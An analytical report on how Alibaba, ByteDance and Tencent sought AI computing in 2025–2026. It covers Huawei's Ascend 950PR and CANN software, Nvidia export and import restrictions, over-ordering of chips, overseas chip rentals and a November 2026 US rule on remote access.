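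Opening CANN helps less directly, by letting customers look for the cause themselves when an operator runs slowly or gives a wrong result. Operators are the ready-made calculations from which developers build models, and the code Huawei promised in 2025 to publish included all of CANN's. ByteDance and Alibaba have the engineers to investigate such problems, but a smaller customer may not.

Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* credits a new version of the software, CANN Next, with much of the chip's appeal. But about a month later, developers told the Financial Times that CANN was hard to use, greatly raised customers' operating costs and, despite improvements, remained at a significant disadvantage to CUDA.

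Both accounts can be right, because CANN could be far better than in 2025 and still far behind CUDA. The software gap also adds a cost that is easy to underestimate. If CUDA lets a company use half of a chip's rated speed and CANN only a third, the company needs 50% more chips of the same rating for the same work, along with the power and space to run them. ByteDance and Alibaba could accept that for a few heavily used models, where one round of tuning benefits millions of requests. A cloud customer with a small model and two engineers would find the extra expense much harder to justify.

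### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, more than a year after its V3 and R1 models shook markets (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). Within hours, Huawei engineers explained their work on the model in a livestream. Huawei announced that its whole range of Ascend SuperNodes, systems that link many chips together, was ready to run V4 (South China Morning Post, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance*).

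Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud both launched V4 that day. Alibaba offered both versions at DeepSeek's own prices, and Tencent offered it on servers in China and through its Singapore gateway. Reuters presented these launches as a sign of the rush for Huawei's chips, but did not report which chips either company used. V4 also runs on Nvidia's chips, and full-scale shipments of the 950PR were not due until the second half of the year. The launches show that both clouds expected heavy demand for V4, but they are weak evidence that either was running it on Ascend in April.

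V4 still gave the companies practical reasons to buy the 950PR. It accepts requests of up to a million tokens, and long requests require a lot of prefill. Its licence lets anyone run and modify it, so a cloud company can sell access to it without developing a rival model. Huawei and DeepSeek had already done much of the work of adapting it to Huawei's chips, so each buyer avoided most of the porting. DeepSeek also told customers that V4-Pro's price could fall significantly once Huawei shipped 950 SuperNodes in volume. A cloud company still running V4-Pro on more expensive hardware might then have trouble matching DeepSeek's price.

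He Hui, a semiconductor analyst at Omdia, told Capacity in *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) that DeepSeek V4 showed leading Chinese models could now run on Chinese hardware. But DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, had already worked with Ascend chips and CANN from its first day, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*, and no comparable rush for the 910C followed. Three other Chinese chipmakers, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, also supported V4 on release day, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

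V4's release could have prompted only the later enquiries, because The Information had reported bulk orders three weeks earlier. According to that report, the companies were partly preparing for V4, so the prospect of the model may have enlarged their first orders.

V4 was a much weaker endorsement of Huawei for training. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that DeepSeek had done most of V4's training on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete one successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* attributes the failure to unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in CANN.

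The same article reports that a team led by Huawei has since used 910Cs for V4-Pro's post-training, the stage that teaches a finished base model to follow instructions and behave safely. Pre-training, which builds the base model, takes far more computation, and V4-Pro's used more than 32 trillion tokens. The post-training work shows that Ascend chips can run the calculations that adjust a very large model's parameters, but not that thousands of them could pre-train such a model.

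### DeepSeek's software for Ascend

On 30 September DeepSeek published programming tools for Ascend, developed with Huawei's help. 龙 reports in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱* that each tool matches one DeepSeek had already released for Nvidia chips. The Ascend tools cover matrix multiplication, communication between chips, selecting data, and the calculations a model uses to find the relevant parts of a long text. DeepSeek said their speed came close to the hardware's limit in several key tests.

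The most important tool for other companies is TileLang, a kernel-writing language that DeepSeek considers simpler than CUDA. DeepSeek first showed that it worked on Nvidia chips and wrote most of the kernels for V4's training in it. DeepSeek now has a fast Ascend version of every TileLang kernel it uses in training, removing one obstacle to training on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek and Huawei also worked on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Huawei had predicted that customers would widely use its systems for training in 2027.

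DeepSeek provided evidence from daily use on 1 December, when it released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips and said the chips were already handling substantial traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour sample. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, half of them received the first token of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, faster than anyone reads. Caching did much to shorten the wait, because DeepSeek had kept its earlier work on most of those tokens and the chips did not have to process them again.

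DeepSeek concluded that Ascend had proved itself in real operations, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. For this one model, the evidence is good, and better than any speed rating. But DeepSeek has unusually skilled engineers and worked closely with Huawei. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can reuse its code, but they would still have to redo part of the work for Qwen, Doubao and Hy, whose designs differ from DeepSeek's.

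### The chip's merits and the lack of alternatives

This software came after the spring orders, so it can't explain them. By spring, the companies had tested the chip and seen CANN improve, but they had also lost access to the Nvidia chips they might have bought instead. Beijing had blocked H20 imports, and the H200 had not arrived because the US and Chinese governments disagreed over the conditions of sale. Both changes happened at once, so the timing of the orders isn't evidence of which mattered more.

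ByteDance's reported RMB40 billion budget is a better guide, because the company drew it up before it could test the 950PR. Huawei's published specifications may have influenced the budget, but good test results can't have. ByteDance had evidently decided that it would need a lot of Huawei chips whether or not the new one turned out well.

The 950PR's own merits, rather than a shortage of Nvidia chips, help explain why the companies chose Huawei over other Chinese suppliers and showed more interest in the 950PR than in the 910C. Reuters reported that the 950PR was the only Chinese chip able to calculate in the more compressed number format, and it cost less than the 910C. Huawei also planned to make it in large numbers, which mattered to buyers who wanted hundreds of thousands. Capacity called Huawei the only viable alternative for large-scale AI computing, but that is too strong, because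 three other Chinese chipmakers had V4 running on the day of its release.

Chinese companies were also moving from developing models to deploying them, and the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, sharply increased demand for inference. This made a chip designed for prefill more useful than it would have been a year earlier. The extra demand would also have left the companies short of computing power even if their Nvidia stocks had lasted.

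The three companies probably turned to Chinese suppliers on this scale mainly because they lacked Nvidia chips, and so much of the money probably went to Huawei mainly because of the 950PR's improvements. They would probably have bought fewer 950PRs and relied more on other Chinese designs if the chip had been as troublesome as the 910C. If the H200 had been freely available, a good 950PR might still have won some prefill and recommendation work, but it seems unlikely to have attracted orders for hundreds of thousands of cards. Epoch AI similarly concludes that Chinese AI developers use more domestic chips than before but still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

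Better software could keep the companies buying from Huawei after the shortage ends, but it also makes leaving easier. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported in October that the system DeepSeek uses to run its models supports both companies' chips. A company that writes its kernels in TileLang can also keep versions for both. For a buyer that wants two suppliers, this is more useful than moving entirely to CANN.

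## Could they buy Nvidia chips for use in China, and did they still want them?

From April 2025, Nvidia could deliver few data-centre chips to buyers in China because the US government restricted exports and the Chinese government restricted imports. Some H200s reached buyers there in the second half of 2026, and that autumn Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed very large orders for a much weaker Nvidia card.

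### The H20, from $16 billion of orders to almost no sales

In the first three months of 2025, Chinese companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips, which Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. The Information reported the figure, citing two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. The buyers feared that Washington would soon ban the chip, so in one quarter they ordered nearly as much as Nvidia had sold in China in the previous year. The orders are good evidence that the companies wanted H20s, but they are not a reliable measure of how many the companies normally used.

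In April, the Trump administration began to require a licence for H20 exports to mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the requirement as a bargaining chip in the US-China tariff dispute. By August, Washington was prepared to license sales in return for 15% of the proceeds, but Fortune (2025) reported that the government had not yet put this payment into a regulation. Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

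Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20 chips. In its summary of Nvidia's earnings call that November, VectorShift says large orders never materialised because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. The Chinese government had by then blocked H20 imports, which explains such a sudden fall much better than competition does. The same companies had ordered huge quantities of the chip at the start of the year, and in June they were still avoiding Huawei's best alternative.

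### Two governments with opposite conditions

For most of 2025, the US government did not let Nvidia sell the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, in China. President Trump announced in December that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January 2026 his administration began to review applications one by one, subject to security conditions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. The government collected its share through a 25% tariff. Nvidia had to bring the chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made, into the United States and incur the tariff before they could go on to China.

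By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said in March that the company finally had its licences.

But at the start of May no H200 had reached a Chinese customer. One person told the Financial Times that US regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only in China, while Beijing had told technology companies to support domestic producers and use Nvidia chips only overseas. Customers could not comply with both governments, so Chinese customs cleared none of the chips.

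The newspaper had two sources for the lack of shipments but only one for the conflicting conditions. Events over the summer fit the explanation that the conditions conflicted, because Beijing let in a few chips for a purpose it accepted and tried to keep the rest outside the mainland.

### The H200s that got through

In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne, includes this account alongside its own reporting.

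Deliveries began around the same time. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, said H200s had started to reach China in very limited numbers, Caixin reports. By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, said a few other technology firms could soon get similar shipments. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, decided on each purchase separately.

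Ten thousand H200s are useful for training but small compared with the Huawei orders. At FP8, they do about as much arithmetic as 25,000 of the slower version of the 950PR, and the technology companies had ordered hundreds of thousands of 950PRs by April. Alibaba's position is less clear than ByteDance's or Tencent's. It had a US licence, and one Reuters source said in November that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but the source did not name the companies.

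Beijing's division between training and inference makes the companies' plans harder to interpret. A company that trained on H200s and answered users' requests with Ascend chips in 2026 might have been following instructions about which chip to use for each job, rather than choosing to use two suppliers.

Regulators wanted most of the remaining allowance to stay outside the mainland and directed buyers towards Hong Kong. This makes sense if Beijing wanted a place that both governments could accept. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs system, and Washington had put it under the same H20 licence rule as the mainland. But Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts, excluding cooling.

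On 6 November, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes.

Eleven days later Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Hopper is the generation that includes the H200. She also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. In August, Nvidia had assumed it would get no data-centre computing revenue from China that quarter. The sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia reported for its data-centre business.

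Most of the Hong Kong stockpile can't have been part of those sales, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, far too little for an H200. On the unofficial market, an eight-card server cost about RMB2 million in late 2025, or around $37,000 per card including the rest of the server. If Nvidia charged no more than that per chip, it sold at least roughly 64,000 chips, enough for six companies to receive 10,000 each.

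Kress did not say why the shipments had stopped or whether they might start again. Beijing had still not approved large imports, Washington had issued new export rules the day before, and Nvidia had just changed its leadership. Caixin interpreted the new management as markedly more cautious about China. Any of these could have been enough to stop the shipments. Whatever the cause, by December Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had no dependable legal source of Nvidia's data-centre chips for use in China.

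### How far Nvidia's share had fallen

Huang repeatedly described what the restrictions had done to Nvidia's business. According to Tom's Hardware, he told investors that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. That figure covers chips for AI data centres in China, not workstation cards or the chips Chinese companies used abroad. Huang had spent months lobbying Washington to allow H200 sales, and a complete loss of the market was his best argument.

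"Zero" was close to the truth in late 2025 and the first half of 2026, but it was wrong for the quarter that ended in October. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China that quarter, mostly from a chip that Beijing was trying to keep out. Huawei's revenue forecast for 2026 averages $3 billion a quarter. The sum is small for Nvidia, but it suggests how quickly the company could have regained a large market share if both governments had let it.

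### Three million workstation cards

With the H200 largely unavailable, the companies turned to Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, which needed no such negotiation. It is a graphics card for powerful professional computers, and is weak enough for Nvidia to sell in China under US export controls. On 20 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards at about $11,400 each. Their orders were potentially worth more than $35 billion. Orders from all customers in China had passed six million cards.

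Nvidia warned customers it could not guarantee these deliveries. One source said partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, and another said Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. Stan reports that two of the sources expected Nvidia to use much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next platform for large data centres. Nvidia planned to send early samples in December and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027.

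The two supply figures are hard to reconcile. Three million cards would cover half of the Chinese orders, five to ten times as much as Nvidia's warning implied. Nvidia may have expected to make far fewer cards than its maximum, or to sell most of the cards outside China. The warning may also have covered only the early deliveries.

In early November, Bloomberg reported an even lower figure. Its sources expected buyers in China to receive tens of thousands of cards, about 1% of their orders, over the next few months. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) puts the end of that period in early 2027. Bloomberg's figure is compatible with the earlier warning, because a new product ships slowly at first and Reuters's percentages probably covered a longer period.

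Bloomberg's report also caused confusion about the size of the orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* describes the total as rising from $35 billion to $70 billion. But six million cards at $11,400 each already come to $68 billion. The larger figure is most likely the total for all of China, which Reuters had reported two weeks earlier, and doesn't show that the three companies had doubled their orders.

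The table shows what each forecast would mean if Nvidia filled the same share of every Chinese order. It uses three million cards for the three companies and six million for all of China.

| Share of orders filled | Where the share comes from | Cards for the three companies | Cards for all buyers in China | Value to the three companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Bloomberg's forecast, up to early 2027 | 30,000 | 60,000 | $0.3 billion |
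| 5% | Low end of Nvidia's warning | 150,000 | 300,000 | $1.7 billion |
| 10% | High end of Nvidia's warning | 300,000 | 600,000 | $3.4 billion |
| 50% | Nvidia's maximum 2027 output, all sold in China | 1.5 million | 3 million | $17.1 billion |

Even at about a tenth of the headline sum, the three companies' purchase would be large, similar in scale to the "hundreds of thousands" of 950PRs reported in April.

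These numbers, like most of what is known about the Huawei orders, come from unnamed people. But one buyer, the Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology, publicly disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s, according to Kwon (2026) in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*. It told its shareholders that shortages and foreign technology rules could delay or reduce the delivery. The disclosure shows that Chinese firms were contracting to buy the card in large quantities and already doubted that they would receive all of them, but it doesn't confirm the three companies' orders.

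### What the card can do

The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 gigabytes of memory and as many processing cores as the RTX 5090, a card Nvidia sells to gamers, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). The Hungarian hardware site ranks it below both the H200 and the B300, a newer data-centre chip that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. The RTX PRO 5500 uses GDDR7, a type of graphics-card memory that is cheaper than HBM but normally slower.

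Reuters's sources said the companies wanted the card mainly for inference. It suits inference better than training because Nvidia did not design it for the large clusters that training needs. Storing a large model such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would take only 29 cards at one byte per parameter, or 15 at 4 bits per parameter.

The Nvidia chip probably appealed to the companies mainly because it can run their existing CUDA programs with some tuning, while Huawei's 950PR requires them to port those programs.

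The two cards also cost about the same. The Nvidia card's price of $11,400 is roughly RMB76,000 at the autumn 2026 exchange rate, close to the 950PR's price in September. The Huawei card also has more memory, so a low price can't explain why the three companies ordered so many of Nvidia's cards.

### Why the RTX 6000D had failed

Chinese companies had shown little interest in a very similar card a year earlier. Nvidia launched that card, the RTX 6000D, in mid-2025, also with its performance cut to meet US rules. Kwon reports that buyers thought it too expensive for what it could do. Stan, citing Reuters's sources, says they also held back because they hoped the US government would soon let them buy something better.

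Both reasons made sense at the time. The companies still had Nvidia chips in stock, and the US government was changing its rules every few months. A firm that spent its budget on a weak card in September might have regretted it if the H200 had arrived in December.

By October 2026 they had waited more than a year. Washington had approved the H200, but Beijing was allowing it in only in small lots, and demand for AI services had grown much faster than the supply of chips. Nvidia had stopped making the RTX 6000D, and its price in China had doubled. The buyers changed their minds because they were short of computing power and had lost hope of getting the chip they wanted, not because the RTX PRO 5500 was a better product. Its performance is similar to the RTX 6000D's.

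This makes the October orders weaker evidence of loyalty to Nvidia than they first appear. A company that badly needs computing power will try to buy any usable card, and Huawei could not supply enough cards to meet demand either. But the orders are hard to reconcile with a decision to switch, because a company that had permanently moved its inference to Huawei would have had little reason to order a workstation card that Nvidia was unlikely to deliver.

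### Over-ordering

Over-ordering may explain much of the size of these orders. If a supplier fills the same fraction of every order, a buyer can get the number it needs by ordering that number divided by the fraction. A company that needs 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order would therefore order a million. If it ordered only 100,000, it would receive 10,000.

Over-ordering leads to more over-ordering. Suppose a supplier has 300,000 cards and three buyers each need 200,000. If each orders only what it needs, orders total 600,000 and the supplier can fill half of each. If the buyers respond by ordering 400,000 each, the total rises to 1.2 million and the supplier can fill only a quarter of each order. If they then order 800,000 each, it can fill only an eighth. Total orders have risen from 600,000 to 2.4 million, but the buyers need no more cards than before and each still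 receives 100,000.

A buyer that orders more than it needs risks receiving the full order. A company that asked for a million cards and needed only 100,000 would then have 900,000 too many, at a cost of more than $10 billion. Deposits and contracts without a right to cancel normally discourage inflated orders because they expose the buyer to this risk. A shortage reduces the risk, since the supplier can't deliver so many cards and the buyer can resell any surplus. After the RTX 6000D doubled in price, Chinese buyers had little reason to worry about being left with unwanted Nvidia cards.

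Over-ordering helps a buyer only if the supplier divides its stock in proportion to orders. Nvidia might instead favour its oldest customers, or those who pay first, and a buyer who knew that would gain little by exaggerating. Buyers must also expect a shortage when they order. The three companies may have placed some orders before Nvidia warned them about supply, and those orders would be closer to what they needed. But they had reason to expect a shortage even without a warning, because the chips they ordered had often failed to arrive over the previous two years.

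### How much of the demand was real?

The three companies needed only 150,000 to 300,000 cards if they expected Nvidia to fill 5% to 10% of their orders and raised those orders enough to compensate fully, but more than three million if they made no adjustment. The order figure alone doesn't show where in that range their actual need fell.

Tencent reportedly planned to spend RMB30 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027, enough for about 390,000 RTX PRO 5500s. If it placed a third of the three companies' orders, it asked for about a million cards, worth some RMB76 billion. The planned spending was a minimum, and Tencent's share of the orders may have been well below a third, but the comparison still suggests that it asked for considerably more than it expected to pay for.

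Prices on the unofficial market are better evidence of how strongly Chinese buyers still preferred Nvidia, because buyers have no reason to pay more than a chip is worth to them. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than RMB6 million for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, AsiaOne reports. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China, cost more than RMB20 million. The H200 price works out to RMB750,000 per card, including the rest of the server. That is about nine times the price of Huawei's 950PR, for 2.5 times the FP8 speed and about 3.5 times the memory bandwidth.

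Some of that premium pays for CUDA and the ability to train large models. These were asking prices from a single source, and the buyers may have been smaller firms with no chance of an import permit. The prices show what an H200 was worth to someone in China, but they are only indirect evidence of how much Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent wanted one. ByteDance and Tencent did, however, take the H200s that Beijing allowed them, months after reportedly placing bulk orders with Huawei.

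The October orders are therefore good evidence that the three companies still wanted Nvidia's products, even weak ones, but they don't reliably show how many the companies would have bought. Their orders for Huawei chips may also overstate how many they needed. If a buyer expected Huawei to fill only 30% of an order, as it had with ByteDance's 910Bs, the buyer might order 300,000 950PRs to get the 90,000 it needed.

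A company can also inflate demand without exaggerating any single order. If it needs 100,000 cards and doubts that either supplier will deliver, it can order 100,000 from Nvidia and 100,000 from Huawei, then cancel or resell the extras. Adding the companies' Nvidia and Huawei orders together would therefore count some demand twice.

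## How much Nvidia computing did they use outside China?

By autumn 2026, ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly arranged to rent about 138,000 advanced AI chips abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. Alibaba was opening more of its own data centres abroad, but the number of Nvidia chips in them is not public. Much of this capacity was still planned or newly contracted, and the strongest evidence of chips already in use covers only about 2,000. In November, a new US rule put nearly all of this capacity in doubt.

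### Renting chips instead of importing them

US rules required a supplier to get a licence before sending an advanced chip to China, or to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. ByteDance therefore couldn't get around the rules by having a Singapore subsidiary buy Nvidia's best chips. But a British or American company could buy them, install them in its own data centre and rent them to that subsidiary, whose engineers would use them over the internet.

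The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, accepted this kind of arrangement long before anyone used it for large AI models. It issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Many American lawmakers came to see this as a loophole, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to close it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

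Renting was also acceptable to Beijing, which had told technology companies to use Nvidia chips only overseas. Renting was the only way in 2026 to use large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips without needing either government to approve each purchase.

Training suited this arrangement particularly well because it needs the strongest chips, but they don't have to be near the company's users. Most of the data moves between chips in the same building, so little has to cross a border. The 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro would take up roughly 130 terabytes as text, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in a little over a day. The trained parameters of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, at 2,400 gigabytes, would take about half an hour to send back to China over the same connection. Alibaba could then run the model there on whatever chips it had, including Huawei's 950PR.

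Inference for users in China is harder to move abroad because sending every request and answer across the border would add delay, and Chinese law restricts sending personal data out of the country. Overseas chips could more easily serve the many customers ByteDance and Alibaba have outside China.

The experience of two smaller Chinese developers shows how much training depended on rented chips. AsiaOne reports that Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model within weeks of the new rule. Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas computing could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year.

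### ByteDance in Norway, Malaysia and Brazil

In the smallest and best-documented arrangement, Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, gave ByteDance access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200s at a data centre in Norway, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200's. Nscale's customer was Spring (SG), a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance that accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

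That information comes from a company filing, not from unnamed people. Revenue this large suggests that ByteDance was already using the chips in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for a US share listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Other ByteDance subsidiaries could be renting chips elsewhere unnoticed, so 2,000 is a minimum for the company's use abroad.

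A much larger project was planned in Malaysia. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s there, with hardware worth more than $2.5 billion. The chips were for AI research outside China and for customers around the world. Reuters relayed the report, and the Chinese business site Huxiu's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026) cited Reuters.

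Huxiu's October article still describes this as a plan, but the summary at its top lists tens of thousands of B200s as deployed, probably because it shortens the article's sentence. Some of the chips may have been running by October, but the March report isn't evidence that they were.

ByteDance is the main tenant of a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. The centre's first phase opened in October 2022, and its planned capacity is 110 megawatts. Another large data centre for ByteDance, near the port of Pecém in Brazil, was due to begin operating in the third quarter of 2027. Its developer had signed a 20-year contract for renewable electricity, so ByteDance's partners, at least, expected it to need computing outside China for a long time.

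### Tencent's lease from Oracle

On 30 September, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had signed its largest overseas lease, for about 100,000 advanced chips from the American cloud company Oracle. Reuters' summary, *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push* (2026), noted that these chips were not available in China. According to a summary by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), the newspaper's two sources said the five-year lease would cost $7 billion, with about 30% payable in advance, and cover several data centres in Southeast Asia.

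Tencent wanted the chips to train its next models and develop AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026). ChinaTechNews presents the deal as fact, but Holloway noted on 1 October in *Tencent's $7bn Oracle chip lease* (2026) that neither Tencent nor Oracle had confirmed it. Downing also noted in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (2026) that neither company had said which chips Tencent was renting.

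Judging by the price, many of the chips in Tencent's deal with Oracle are probably older or weaker than B200s. Seven billion dollars for 100,000 chips over five years comes to $70,000 a chip, or about $1.60 an hour. Downing puts this 43% below the standard rate for renting an H100, which has the same processor design as the H200 but less memory. The hardware for ByteDance's planned B200s was expected to cost at least $69,000 a chip, before any electricity or staff, so Oracle would struggle to make money renting out B200s at Tencent's price. But Oracle can buy hardware more cheaply than a small company, and Tencent's advance payment of about $2.1 billion would reduce what Oracle had to borrow.

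It is less clear when the chips would become available. The Financial Times said the lease had already affected Tencent's free cash flow in the second quarter, so Tencent may have paid part of the cost by the end of June. It could have been using some of the capacity before the deal became public, or paying to reserve chips that Oracle had not yet installed.

### Alibaba's data centres abroad

Alibaba opened two data centres in Johor in June 2026, bringing its total in Malaysia to five. In September it said that over the following year it would enter Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands and expand in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, France and elsewhere. It set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032.

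These sites can't be added directly to ByteDance's and Tencent's rented chips, because Alibaba Cloud runs websites, databases and business software for foreign customers as well as AI models. Huxiu warns against counting every overseas data centre as a place for training Qwen. Owning the buildings also didn't exempt Alibaba from export controls, because a supplier already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company abroad. Without a licence, Alibaba needed a partner that would own the chips.

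Even so, Alibaba was planning to use a lot of Nvidia hardware abroad. There are few indications of how much. AsiaOne reported in December that Alibaba's planned overseas spending on Nvidia chips and related equipment was larger than Tencent's, but it gave no amount.

### Planned and running capacity

The table gives the reported size of each arrangement and what was known about its progress by autumn 2026.

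| Company and partner | Place | Reported size | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Nscale | Norway | More than 2,000 B200s | Customer provided most of Nscale's 2025 revenue |
| ByteDance, Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, over $2.5 billion | Planned in March 2026 |
| ByteDance, Omnia | Brazil | No chip count | First operation planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Tencent, Oracle | Southeast Asia | About 100,000 unnamed chips, $7 billion over five years | Lease reportedly signed, start date unknown |
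| Alibaba Cloud | Malaysia | Five data centres, no chip count | Open |
| Alibaba Cloud | Turkey, Finland, the Netherlands and others | No chip count | Announced in September 2026 for the following year |

If the two largest projects went ahead in full, their computing power would be comparable to that of the Huawei orders reported in spring. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 teraflops in FP8, so 36,000 of them would do as much arithmetic as roughly 200,000 of the slower version of the 950PR. If Tencent's leased chips were about as fast as the H200, they would match another 250,000. By the same measure, the 2,000 B200s in Norway match only about 11,000 950PRs. The Nvidia chips would also have much faster memory.

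Figures for the Chinese chip market are therefore a poor guide to what these companies used. Huxiu cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Huawei would have more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8%. Such a forecast would normally leave out chips that Tencent rents from Oracle in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that remote access through overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. The estimate covers all Chinese companies and predates the change in US rules.

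### The US rule of November 2026

On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to restrict this kind of renting. The bureau said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The rule followed Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing to Chinese customers. US officials suspected Megaspeed of also diverting Nvidia chips into China, which would have been illegal even under the old rules.

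The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register. It is an "interim final rule", which means it applied before the public could comment. ABC News reported incorrectly that the rule took effect immediately.

The main rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), now requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. A company counts as based where its headquarters or ultimate parent is, so ByteDance can't avoid the rule by renting through Spring in Singapore. The bureau reviews applications case by case, so it can approve some.

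The limit for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The US government calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed in teraflops by the number of bits in the numbers it is using. An H200 performs 1,979 teraflops at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800. A B200's is about 36,000. A data centre passes the limit when it provides Chinese companies with about 760 H200s or 334 B200s.

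This limit is low for the companies' overseas projects. ByteDance's chips in Norway exceed it six times over, and the planned cluster in Malaysia would exceed it more than 100 times over. Dividing the chips between sites would not help much. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres together if they share work and data as a single system. Even if Oracle split Tencent's 100,000 chips equally among 100 unconnected sites, each site would exceed the limit if the chips were as fast as the H200.

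The rule restricts computing for both running and training advanced models, as the bureau explicitly intended. A few hundred B200s are too few to train a leading large model in a reasonable time, but they can handle requests from many users.

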